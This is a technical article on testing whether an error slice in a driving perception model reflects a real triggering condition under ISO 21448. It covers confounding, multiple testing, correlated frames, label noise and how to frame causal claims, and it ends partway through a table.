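# Testing whether an error slice in a perception model names a real triggering condition

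## Error slices, triggering conditions and why a high error rate does not show a cause

An error slice is a subset of test data on which a perception model fails much more often than average. A perception model is the part of a driver-assistance or automated-driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including where the pedestrians, vehicles, lanes and signs are. Engineers describe a slice by attributes recorded for each image or object, such as "night", "rain" or "small pedestrian". The attribute that names the slice may cause the failures or merely occur alongside their cause, and the error rate can be the same in both cases.

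The difference matters for ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. The standard requires manufacturers to identify "triggering conditions", which are conditions on the road that set off dangerous behaviour in a system without a fault. Error slices are an obvious place to look for them, but someone has to find out whether "night" or "dark clothing" causes the errors before the safety analysis lists it as a triggering condition.

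### A detector and one of its weak slices

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, tested Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, on BDD100k, a public collection of driving images with many night scenes. They cropped the annotated pedestrians from the images, dropped those that covered few pixels, and labelled the rest with metadata attributes, which are recorded descriptions of an image or object. The labels for age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur came from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and those for occlusion came from the dataset's annotations. They then searched single attributes and pairs of attributes for groups with a high miss rate.

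The detector missed about 5.7% of the pedestrians on average. Among the 508 labelled "not blurred" and "dark clothing", it missed about 21% after a correction for labelling mistakes.

Each pedestrian gets an error value of 1 if the detector missed them and 0 if it found them, and the error rate of a slice is the average of those values over its members. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on finding slices in object detection, gives the traditional criterion that a group is an error slice if its average error exceeds the average over all the data by more than a chosen threshold. Gannamaneni and colleagues set their cut-off for this detector at one and a half times the overall rate, or roughly 8.6%. Both rules compare a slice's average error with the overall average, and neither tests why the two differ.

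Another slice in the same results shows why the comparison is weak evidence of a cause. The detector missed 12.6% of the 773 pedestrians labelled simply "not blurred", more than twice the average. The label is probably often wrong or associated with something else that causes the misses, since it is hard to believe that sharp images make a detector overlook people.

Dark clothing is harder to dismiss as a cause because a dark coat on a dark road gives the detector little contrast. But people in dark coats may also appear more often in the night scenes, or CLIP may label a coat dark because the whole photograph is dark. A further slice, "not blurred" and "occluded", has a miss rate of 22% and probably shares many pedestrians with the dark-clothing slice. Gannamaneni and colleagues do not try to choose between such explanations. They point to root-cause analysis as the later step that could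 separate correlation from causation.

The same problem arises with attributes that almost certainly do matter. On KITTI, another public driving dataset, *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a detector that missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away, at an average of 16.9 metres against 13.2. A distant pedestrian covers fewer pixels and is harder to detect even when fully visible, so distance may explain some of the 24-percentage-point gap. Occlusion surely accounts for a good part of it, but the two miss rates alone are not enough to determine how much.

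Which attributes get recorded depends largely on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving function's designers intend it to work. The ODD may cover road types, times of day, weather and the state of the vehicle. Slices defined by these attributes are easy to understand and act on. But if a cause is not among the recorded attributes, no slice will be named after it, and the failures it produces will appear under a recorded attribute that correlates with it. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, give the example of a classifier that does badly on one breed of dog. The breed's size may be the reason, in which case the breed does cause the errors, with size as the mediator. Or the cause may be the camera, if many of the photographs of that breed were taken with a different model.

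### From a missed pedestrian to harm

Road-vehicle safety engineering has two fields, functional safety and safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that functional safety, the subject of the ISO 26262 series, concerns malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts. A broken camera sensor is one example. SOTIF concerns systems that work as built but are still dangerous because their specification or performance is inadequate, such as a working camera system that cannot pick out a pedestrian against a dark hedge.

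The standard (ISO, 2022) sets out a chain of cause and effect, which *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) divides between design time and run time. At design time, the system already contains a functional insufficiency, which is a limitation of its specification or technical performance. For example, a detector may be poor at finding low-contrast pedestrians, but this does no harm while the car is passing well-lit ones.

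At run time the car meets a triggering condition, which activates the insufficiency, and the detector reports an empty road where a person is standing. The standard's term for such a result in one element of the system is an output insufficiency. Alone or together with output insufficiencies in other elements, it contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. In this example, the car does not brake. If the scenario also puts the pedestrian in the car's path, the result is a hazardous event, which leads to harm if nobody gains control of it in time.

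An error slice comes early in this chain because it is a set of output insufficiencies in one component. A missed detection may not lead to hazardous behaviour if, for example, a radar detects the same pedestrian. The standard therefore distinguishes a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point one, which does so only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. So even after proving what causes a detector's errors, an engineer still has to determine how the vehicle behaves when they occur.

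ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a reaction of the system. That reaction must contribute to hazardous behaviour, or to an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when they should be watching the road. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to that mistake. The example does not specify the circumstance, and finding it takes most of the effort in practice. The 2022 wording was still current in July 2026, when the second edition was a working draft.

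"Initiator" implies causation, as do "initiating event" and "activating event", the synonyms listed in the CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility. Claiming that dark clothing initiates the misses means claiming that the detector would have been more likely to find the same pedestrian, at the same spot and in the same light, in a pale coat. The slice statistic does not establish this, because it compares pedestrians in dark coats with the whole test set, which consists mostly of other people in other places.

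The ISO standard allows the term "potential triggering condition" where the ability to initiate the reaction "is not yet established". The term applies to the attribute, or combination of attributes, that an engineer suspects of causing the errors in a slice. This suspected cause may be called the candidate condition.

### Luminance and weather

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) uses a small worked example to show how a statistic can mislead about a cause. A camera-based detector sometimes misses objects. The light on an object, its luminance, affects the miss rate. Weather affects both the miss rate and luminance, since snow in this example usually comes with poor light. The example's numbers do not come from a real system.

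| Weather | Share of cases | Low / medium / high luminance in that weather | Miss rate at low / medium / high luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 5% / 40% / 55% | 4.0% / 3.5% / 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 20% / 60% / 20% | 7.5% / 7.0% / 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 60% / 30% / 10% | 11.0% / 9.0% / 10.5% |

Take the slice "low luminance". It contains 5% of the sunny cases, 20% of the rainy ones and 60% of the snowy ones, which makes 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.15 of all the data. Sun therefore supplies 20% of the slice, rain 40% and snow 40%. The miss rate an engineer would observe is the average over this mixture:

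0.2 × 4.0% + 0.4 × 7.5% + 0.4 × 11.0% = 8.2%

Weather is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the candidate condition and the errors and so makes them occur together. Snow makes up 40% of the slice but only 10% of the whole dataset, and the detector does badly in snow at any luminance. Dark images can therefore look like a serious weakness next to the overall miss rate of 5.5%, whether or not darkness causes the misses.

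To measure the effect of luminance itself, one has to change the light and leave the weather alone. Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation for this kind of intervention. P(miss | L = low) is the miss rate among cases that happen to be dark, while P(miss | do(L = low)) is the miss rate that would result if someone set luminance to low in every case without changing the causes of luminance. On a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, the intervention corresponds to deleting the arrows that lead into luminance, since the weather no longer affects how bright the scene is.

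Written out, with the sum running over the three kinds of weather w, the two quantities are:

P(miss | L = low) = Σ P(w | L = low) × P(miss | L = low, w)

P(miss | do(L = low)) = Σ P(w) × P(miss | L = low, w)

The miss rates on the right are identical in both lines. Only the weights differ. The first line uses the weather found in dark images, the second the weather as it is in general. The second line is valid because weather is the only common cause of luminance and misses in this example. With the general weather the sum becomes:

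0.6 × 4.0% + 0.3 × 7.5% + 0.1 × 11.0% = 5.75%

The same sums for the other two values complete the picture.

| Luminance | Miss rate observed | Miss rate with luminance set by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

The causal effect of a condition is the miss rate with the condition set minus the miss rate with a nominal reference value set. Setting luminance to low instead of medium raises the miss rate by 0.65 percentage points. The observed gap between low and medium luminance is 2.9 points, so most of that gap comes from the weather.

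For high luminance, even the direction of the effect differs from what the observed miss rates suggest. Bright scenes have the lowest observed miss rate of the three luminance levels because more than four fifths of them are sunny, but setting every scene to high luminance would give the highest miss rate. A steady trend in observed miss rates does not rule out this kind of error. *GH-ESD* proposes replacing the hard boundary of a slice with a graded test, in which errors must rise consistently as an image fits the description more strongly. "Dark" would pass, because the observed miss rate rises from 4.8% to 5.3% to 8.2% as luminance falls, but setting every scene to the middle level would give the lowest miss rate.

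Gansch and colleagues then ask what an engineer would do with each set of numbers if the remedy were a filter that adjusts the brightness of camera images before they reach the detector. An engineer who relies on the observed rates brightens images, since brighter seems better, and the overall miss rate rises from 5.5% to 5.66%. (That figure follows from the tables if the filter raises half of the medium images to high brightness, raises a tenth of the dark ones to medium and leaves bright ones unchanged.) An engineer who relies on the intervention results steers towards medium brightness, brightening the same tenth of the dark images but also darkening 40% of the bright ones, and the miss rate falls to 5.39%. These differences are small, and the calculation assumes that changing brightness in software affects the detector exactly as a change in the light would, which a real project would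 have to check. In real systems too, a reasonable engineer who reads a correct statistic can choose a remedy that makes the detector worse.

A correlation also does not show which variable affects the other. Of the objects the detector missed, 22% were in low luminance, compared with 15% of all objects, so learning that an object was missed raises the probability that it was in low luminance. Forcing the detector to output a miss, however, would not change the light. The direction of cause is obvious here because we know how cameras work, but the probabilities alone do not establish it.

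Confounding often exaggerates an effect without reversing it. In a larger model, again with invented numbers, Gansch and colleagues let object size and traffic density influence both occlusion and the misses of a two-sensor system. Setting occlusion to "none" by intervention cuts the miss rate by a factor of 1.97, whereas the overall miss rate is 2.49 times the rate observed among unoccluded objects. Occlusion is a real cause in this model, but a safety case based on the observed figure would overstate the benefit of removing it.

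### What a wrong answer costs

Accepting an attribute that doesn't cause the errors wastes money, because the usual remedy for a weak slice is more training data of the same kind, which is expensive to collect and label. Gannamaneni and colleagues grouped pedestrians in simulated street scenes by the digital figure used to draw them, and picked out the two figures on which a segmentation model did worst. When they compared pedestrians drawn with each of these figures to similar pedestrians drawn with the figures on which the model did best, the deficit nearly disappeared for one figure and persisted for the other. Adding more images of the first figure would have been ineffective, and the training set already held a fairly large number of them.

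Blaming the wrong cause can also lead a manufacturer to set the wrong limits on a function. In the luminance example, a manufacturer who blamed poor light might switch the function off in the dark but leave it on in bright snow, where it misses 10.5% of objects.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real trigger or never suspect it. Patel and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A scenario whose trigger nobody has recognised stays among the unknown hazardous ones, so nobody designs a countermeasure or a test for it. High luminance in the example would go unrecognised because a search for weak slices would never flag the value with the lowest miss rate.

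Omitting a real trigger is more dangerous than accepting a false one, because an omitted trigger can stay hidden until a vehicle meets it in traffic. A wrongly accepted attribute has a fair chance of being discovered, since the retrained model usually keeps failing on the slice. It can still go unnoticed if the new training data happens to address the real cause. For example, new images of dark coats taken at night would also help the model with night scenes, and the engineer would credit the coats.

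An engineer with a candidate condition first checks that the slice is real, then writes down the causal claim and the competing explanations. The engineer then runs tests, roughly in order of the resources they need: comparing recorded cases that are alike in everything except the condition, editing images so that only the condition changes, varying it alone in simulation, and staging the scene again in the real world. The results may disagree, so the engineer has to weigh them before deciding whether the condition is specific enough to record.

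## Checking that the slice is real before asking what causes it

A search for causes is wasted if the slice's high error rate is an artefact. The rate may be high because a tool searched through many slices and reported the worst, because one event was counted many times, or because the model that labelled the images made mistakes. Even when the errors are real, the slice's description may not fit the objects on which the detector fails. An engineer can check for all four problems using recorded data and some hand labelling before planning any experiment.

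### The worst of many slices

Suppose a tool examines 500 slices of 100 objects each, with no object in more than one slice, and the detector's true miss rate is 10% in every slice. The number of misses in a slice varies around 10 by chance, with a standard deviation of 3. A given slice has a 0.2% chance of reaching 20 misses, but the chance that at least one of the 500 does is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. The worst slice will most likely have an observed miss rate of 19 or 20%, about twice the true rate. About 36 slices will reach 15%, which meets the cut-off Gannamaneni and colleagues used, one and a half times the overall rate.

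Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Clinical researchers know it from searching trial data for a group of patients whom a drug harms or helps. As *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains, when researchers choose a group because its estimated effect is extreme, that estimate is biased towards the extreme. A confidence interval computed as if they had chosen the group in advance will contain the true value too rarely.

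Testing each slice for significance does not solve the problem. In the example, about 20 of the 500 slices will have 16 misses or more, enough to pass a test at the usual 5% level. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, point out that even eight such tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 500 slices, the level becomes 0.01%, and a slice needs 24 misses to pass.

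That is a hard threshold to reach, but an engineer can lower it by splitting the data, using one part to search for slices and the other to estimate the error rates of the few it finds. If the engineer tests the ten worst slices on the second part, with 100 objects per slice, the correction is for ten tests, and 19 misses are enough. The error rate of a slice that looked bad only by chance will usually fall back to around 10% on the new data, so such a fall is a sign that the slice was an artifact of the search.

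Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each step. In a simulation of subgroup searches, *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) used 1,000 individuals to find groups and a separate 500 to estimate the effects. The 95% intervals from the separate sample contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were wide. Methods that estimated effects from the search data did poorly unless they shrank the estimates towards zero.

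In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) applied both remedies to classifiers on tabular data about people and loans. They split each dataset into four equal parts, for training, searching, significance testing and final evaluation. To test a slice, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance from the testing part and counted those on which the classifier did at least as badly. They then applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the slices that pass. The correction remains valid when the tests depend on each other, as they do in practice because slices overlap.

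A search with no preference for larger slices mostly returned groups close to the minimum size of 20. Across five datasets, only one of the 25 worst slices passed the test when the performance measure was how well the classifier ranked positive cases above negative ones. A search that also favoured large and balanced slices did much better on big datasets. On a census dataset of almost 200,000 people, 99 of 100 slices passed, but on a credit-approval dataset of 690 people, none of 41 did. Images may behave differently from tables, but with both, picking the worst of many slices favours those that look bad by chance.

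P-values alone are not enough to rank slices by importance, because they depend on slice size as well as error rate. *FreaAI* (2021), an earlier slice-finding tool that left corrections for multiple testing to future work, gives an example from income data. A slice of 8,538 people with 79.7% accuracy had a much lower p-value than a slice of 122 people with 68.8% accuracy. Chung and colleagues therefore also require a minimum effect size, meaning the performance gap must be large compared with the ordinary variation between cases.

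Recent image tools search on a much larger scale. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) labelled 2,481 KITTI images and listed every slice of at least ten members that three attributes can define. They counted a slice as an error slice if the model's average score on it was at least 0.2 below its overall score. They applied no significance test and found between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices for each of four detectors. Many of these slices surely contain the same objects under different descriptions, and some are probably due to chance. If a detector misses 10% of objects, a random group of ten will contain three or more misses, enough to meet the 0.2 threshold, 7% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because HiBug2 scores detections by how well the boxes overlap. Still, a slice from such a list needs a fresh estimate before anyone works on it.

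### Many frames, few drives

The calculations above treat every object as an independent observation, which is rarely valid for driving data. A scene in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, lasts about 20 seconds and has annotations every half second. If a detector misses one pedestrian in a dark coat throughout such a scene, the slice "dark clothing" gains about 40 misses. In a slice of 500 pedestrians, that one person would raise the miss rate from 6% to 13%.

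Holding out data does not help if frames of the same drive end up on both sides of the split, because the same pedestrian is then missed in both. The engineer has to keep each recorded sequence on one side of the split and count sequences, rather than frames, as the independent units.

Patel and Jung (2026) show how much this changes the conclusions in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They studied detectors that find cars using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by laser. Each detector combines four networks trained from different random starting points. A detection gets a high uncertainty value if the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ (the spatial indicator) or if their confidence scores for a car being there are low (the existence indicator). The system rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.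 The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames.

A threshold's statistical guarantee holds only for the kind of data used to select it. Patel and Jung therefore select a threshold under one condition, such as near distance, and test it unchanged under another, such as far distance. Their "applicability test" computes a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections under the new condition. The new condition is "applicable" if the whole interval lies within the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval lies above it, and "not determined" if the interval spans it. They set the error probability at 5%, so each definite outcome has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, provided the units are independent.

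They also derive the smallest amount of data that could show a target to be met. The most favourable data possible contains no wrong detections at all. If each unit is either clean or entirely wrong, and the true share of wrong detections is just above the limit α, then n independent units will all be clean with a probability of about (1 − α)ⁿ. That probability must not exceed the error probability δ, which gives:

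n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Selecting a threshold for a limit of 1% (δ = 0.05) takes at least 299 units, and testing it (δ = 0.025) takes at least another 368. Any unit with a wrong detection raises these numbers.

Patel and Jung ran the test on KITTI and nuScenes, counting frames first and then recorded sequences. They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance and added looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration.

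| | Counted in frames | Counted in recorded sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data in nuScenes | 6,019 | 150 |
| Validation data in KITTI | 3,769 | 45 |
| Definite outcomes, out of 240 | 168 | 5 |
| Target not applicable at the 1% limit | After some changes of distance and of dataset | Never |
| Not applicable at the 10% limit after a change to far distance or rain | On at least four of five random splits, for at least one indicator | Never |

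When counted in frames, the results look like confirmed weaknesses. At the 1% limit, the target failed on all five random splits when a threshold selected on nuScenes was applied to KITTI, although this changes the sensor, the location and the trained detector together. It failed on one of five splits when a threshold selected at near distance on KITTI was applied at far distance. Rain produced failures only at the exploratory limits, not at 1%. When thresholds selected in clear weather at the 10% limit were applied in rain, the share of wrong detections rose from about 9% to 17% for the existence indicator.

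When sequences are counted instead of frames, no failures remain. The 10% limit was met in all five definite outcomes, and every other outcome was undecided. The rain data comes from 24 scenes. That left 9 to 12 scenes for selecting a threshold and 9 to 12 for testing it, but even the 10% limit requires 29 and 36, respectively. The 968 rainy frames therefore come from too few scenes to show whether rain is harmless.

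In an additional run, Patel and Jung kept sequences whole when dividing the data but still counted frames, and the failures that had appeared on at least four of five splits appeared again. The difference therefore came mainly from the number of units counted, not from near-identical frames leaking between the parts. Even 150 scenes may overstate the number of independent units, since several can come from one continuous recording with the same car, day and weather.

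A threshold can also meet its target and still be useless on the road. Where a transferred threshold satisfied the 1% limit, it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections and so withheld most of the cars from the system that plans the vehicle's path. The area under the ROC curve, a standard summary of detector quality, does not reveal the problem in rain. It measures how well the uncertainty values separate wrong detections from correct ones, and it was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. Wrong detections had instead become more common, rising from 33% to 42% of all detections, and were spread differently over the frames. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so Patel and Jung do not attribute the change to the rain itself.

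The minimum of 299 or 368 units applies to showing that a detector is good enough, but a few sequences with many errors can be enough to show that it is not. To check an error slice, the engineer can compute one error rate per sequence, test those rates, and see whether the slice's error rate stays high without its worst sequence. If the result depends on one or two drives, it is still unclear whether the slice is real, and the next step is to record the condition on more drives.

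### Labels assigned by a model

Slices also depend on labels. CLIP, the model that labelled clothing and blur in the pedestrian example, makes many mistakes on small crops from street scenes. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 crops by hand for each attribute. On BDD100k, 76% of the pedestrians labelled "dark clothing" wore dark clothes, and CLIP correctly labelled only about 30% of the brightly dressed pedestrians.

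Label mistakes usually make a weak slice look milder than it is, because they mix ordinary objects into the slice and send some of its members elsewhere. The correction for this follows from two equations. Let p be the precision of the label, meaning the share of objects with the label that truly have the attribute, and let q be the share of correct negatives, meaning the share of objects without the label that truly lack the attribute. If a is the true error rate of objects with the attribute and b that of objects without it, the observed rates are:

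observed inside the slice = p × a + (1 − p) × b

observed outside the slice = (1 − q) × a + q × b

Solving for a gives the corrected error rate of the slice:

a = (q × observed inside − (1 − p) × observed outside) / (p + q − 1)

If precision is 0.70, the share of correct negatives is 0.95, and the observed error rates are 20% inside the slice and 10% outside, the corrected rate inside the slice is (0.95 × 20% − 0.30 × 10%) / 0.65, or about 24.6%. The rate outside falls to 9.2%, so the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 15.4.

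In general, the correction divides the observed gap by p + q − 1. If the labels are no better than guessing, this divisor is zero and the data contains no information about the attribute. When the divisor is close to zero, small errors in p and q produce large errors in the corrected gap. On BDD100k, the precision was 0.71 for "blurred" and 0.48 for "not blurred", so the divisor is 0.19 and the correction multiplies the gap by more than five. With only 60 checks per label, the divisor is uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way, so the multiplier could be anywhere from under four to about ten. The miss rates of all the slices defined by "not blurred", including the one with dark clothing, are therefore much less certain than they appear.

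Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with human labels, using a classifier that often failed to recognise people in hats as persons. For women in hats, CLIP's labels gave an error rate of 38%, the correction raised it to 61%, and the true rate was 69%. For people with hats and no beard, the correction raised the observed rate from 33% to 69%, overshooting the true rate of 51%. Without correction, the worst slice was people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP labels pale skin badly. The method discarded that slice because the correction would have divided by a number too close to zero.

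All this assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the labelling errors. That is, among objects that have the attribute, the detector must fail equally often on those that CLIP labelled correctly and those it labelled wrongly, and the same must hold among objects that lack it. The full equation has extra terms for differences between these rates, but measuring them takes a lot of hand labelling, so Gannamaneni and colleagues left those terms out of the search. They report that the assumption does not always hold in their experiments.

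Low resolution often makes it fail, since a pedestrian made of few pixels is hard both to label and to detect. An invented example shows how badly the correction can then go wrong. Of 1,000 pedestrians, 200 wear dark clothes, and 100 appear at low resolution, spread evenly over both kinds of clothing. The detector misses 5% of the clear pedestrians and 50% of the low-resolution ones, whatever they wear. The labelling model labels every clear pedestrian correctly but labels every low-resolution one "dark".

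| Pedestrians | Number | Label | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, dark clothes | 180 | Dark | 9 |
| Clear, pale clothes | 720 | Pale | 36 |
| Low resolution, dark clothes | 20 | Dark | 10 |
| Low resolution, pale clothes | 80 | Dark | 40 |

Clothing makes no difference here, and the true miss rate is 9.5% for both kinds. Yet the model misses 59 of the 280 pedestrians labelled "dark", or 21%, against 5% of the rest. Applying the correction with a precision of 0.71 and no wrong negative labels raises the 21% to 27.5%, which is further from the true rate.

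Gannamaneni and colleagues left out the smallest pedestrians, partly for this reason. Doing so reduces the problem, but the result then applies only to larger pedestrians. A more direct check is to hand-label a sample of objects from inside and outside the slice, then compare the detector's miss rates where the labelling model was right and where it was wrong. If the rates differ clearly, the engineer should use human labels for this attribute and drop the correction.

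Chen and colleagues are less concerned about errors in HiBug2's labels, which come from GPT-4. They argue that a few wrongly labelled images hardly change a slice's average. This is reasonable when the errors are few and the slice is large, but it does not apply when a label is wrong half the time or a slice has only ten images.

### Descriptions that fit the wrong objects

Some tools work without labels, grouping images that a model represents similarly and often gets wrong. A person then has to say what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this correctly.

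Researchers trained an image model to recognise everyday objects in COCO, a large photo collection, and ran two slice-finding algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they drew random images in which the model had missed the object. Each of the three methods supplied four slices per object, 60 in all. Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at 20 images, described a group of images on which the model does badly, and marked the images that fitted their description. Three students described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

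For each description, the researchers then collected a new sample of up to 40 matching images, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the sample was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to test 136 hypotheses, and 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random baseline. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant.

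The number of images in a slice that fitted a description was almost uncorrelated with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the failures within a group and leave out the successes. For example, 20 giraffes that the model missed may all be behind trees, even though the model finds hundreds of other giraffes behind trees.

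The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices from the algorithms, and for 30% they gave three different ones. The study was small, used student participants, and covered simpler subjects than traffic, but crowded street scenes are probably no easier to describe.

The remedy is to test the description the same way the researchers graded the answers. First, a second person should describe the slice independently. The engineer writes down their own description, gathers fresh images that fit it without looking at the model's output, and measures the error rate on all of them. If the two descriptions differ, the engineer tests both.

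Tools from 2025 reverse the order and start with the description. In HiBug2, GPT-4 proposes attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, then labels every image before the search for slices begins. Each slice therefore contains all the images with certain labels, including those the model handled well, which removes the selective sampling that misled the students. HiBug2 also deletes a slice if adding an attribute did not worsen average performance.

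*GH-ESD* tests hypotheses written as whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which a language model generates from general knowledge and descriptions of the data. A second model, which takes both images and text, scores each object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the phrase. The tool keeps objects scoring above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a line relating score to error within a sliding window. It accepts the hypothesis if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2. In the published examples, "very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend, and there were too few cars heavily hidden by trees to judge that hypothesis.

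Whole phrases describe failures better than lists of attributes. Three computer vision researchers defined reference slices for a benchmark of real detector errors, and a language model judged how well each tool's output agreed with them. Of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses, 74% matched a reference slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 slices.

However, the acceptance rule is also weak, because a window may contain as few as five objects and taking the steepest of many slopes is again selection by search. *GH-ESD* also reports a variant that requires a strong and significant rank correlation between score and error. It performed about as well and remained stable under a correction for the number of hypotheses, so it is the better choice for a safety analysis.

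Neither tool tests causes. Chen and colleagues report that BLIP, an image-and-text model, tends to mistake black bears for sloth bears when man-made objects such as a zoo fence are in the picture. The fence may cause the error, but zoo photographs may also differ in light, distance and posture. Chen and colleagues also retrained a classifier on 20 more images from the slice of white, sitting teddy bears, and its accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. This doesn't identify the cause either, because the new images shared the colour, the posture and anything else common to white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy also rose from 84% to 86.2% on slices that shared only one of the two attributes, and Chen and colleagues conclude that separate error slices are not necessarily separate faults.

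*CB-SLICE* (2026) comes closer to an explanation by training a model to recognise named concepts in the images. It distinguishes slices where the model gets a concept wrong from slices where the model recognises every concept but the combination is rare. This can suggest what to investigate, such as poor recognition of dark clothing or too few images of dark coats in the rain. But the tool uses only recorded images and does not change one condition to see whether the errors go away.

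## Stating the causal claim and listing its rivals

A slice that passes these checks still has only a label, such as "rain", which is too broad to test in an experiment. Neurohr gives rain, fog, glare, night and potholes as examples of potential triggering conditions. These terms are useful for starting a search, but before testing one, the engineer has to state what changes, what it changes from, and which errors the change should make more frequent.

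### The parts of a claim

A testable claim specifies a condition, a reference value, a model version, an error measure and a population of scenes. Leaving out any of them can change the answer.

The condition needs a measurable boundary. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, treat a suspected influence as a variable with two values, present and absent, and use heavy rain as an example. An American meteorological glossary puts the boundary at 7.6 mm in an hour, while the German weather service puts it at 10 mm, so 9 mm in an hour is heavy rain only by the American definition. If the boundary is very low, drizzle fills the "heavy rain" group and the effect may vanish.

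The choice of reference value can reverse the direction of an effect. In the invented two-sensor model of Gansch and colleagues, average traffic multiplies the miss rate by 1.6 compared with low traffic. Compared with all other traffic, it multiplies the rate by 0.29, because that group includes the dense traffic that produces most of the misses.

The claim applies to one version of the model, since retraining can remove a weakness or add one. It also applies to one kind of error. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) found that reflections from the road barely changed the miss rate of a LiDAR-based car detector. But reflections are better known for making LiDAR detect objects that are not there, an error the miss rate does not count.

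Finally, an effect is an average over some population of scenes. Koopmann and colleagues call the limits of that population the context. In a study of tyre friction, they limited the context to curved roads and junctions without temporary changes such as roadworks, and excluded other vehicles that would influence the car's behaviour. A narrow context makes the causes easier to model, but the result covers fewer situations in the operational design domain.

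### Three claims inside "rain"

Rain affects the camera, the road and the air between the camera and the object. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) separates such influences by tracing a factor such as glare back to its sources, which may be the camera, the object to be detected, or something else in the scene such as the sun. Applying this approach to a camera that misses pedestrians in the rain yields at least three claims.

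| Claim | What changes | Reference value | What to expect if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops on the lens cause misses | Water on the lens or the windscreen in front of it | Clean, dry glass, same scene | Misses fall just after the wiper passes and continue after the rain stops, until the glass dries |
| Reflections from the wet road cause misses | Water on the road surface | Dry road, same lamps and headlights | Misses continue after the rain stops and are most common near bright lights at night |
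| Reduced contrast causes misses | Rain and mist in the air | Clear air, same light | Misses increase with distance and stop when the air clears, even if the road is still wet |

The remedies also differ, since a better wiper would help with drops on the lens but not with reflections. A fourth possible claim is that the errors come from umbrellas and hoods, which change people's outlines in the rain.

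Simulation can separate these claims only if the engineer varies each condition separately. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated run in which a car recognised a stop sign dangerously late, and attributes the delay to heavy precipitation and cloud combined with a parked vehicle that partly hid the sign. A single run in which several conditions change cannot show how much each contributed, or whether one alone would have been enough. The simulator has separate settings for precipitation, fog and the height of the sun, so further runs could vary one at a time.

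### Which attributes to hold fixed

The next step is to draw a causal graph of the scene. The engineer writes down the candidate condition, the error, every recorded attribute, and any unrecorded attribute that seems relevant. The engineer then draws an arrow from one item to another if changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, could change the second.

An arrow means only that a direct influence is possible. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption, as Koopmann and colleagues point out, because it rules that influence out. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to draw the arrow.

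The graph determines the role of every other attribute. The table uses dark clothing as the candidate condition.

| Role | Example | Hold it fixed? | Result of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
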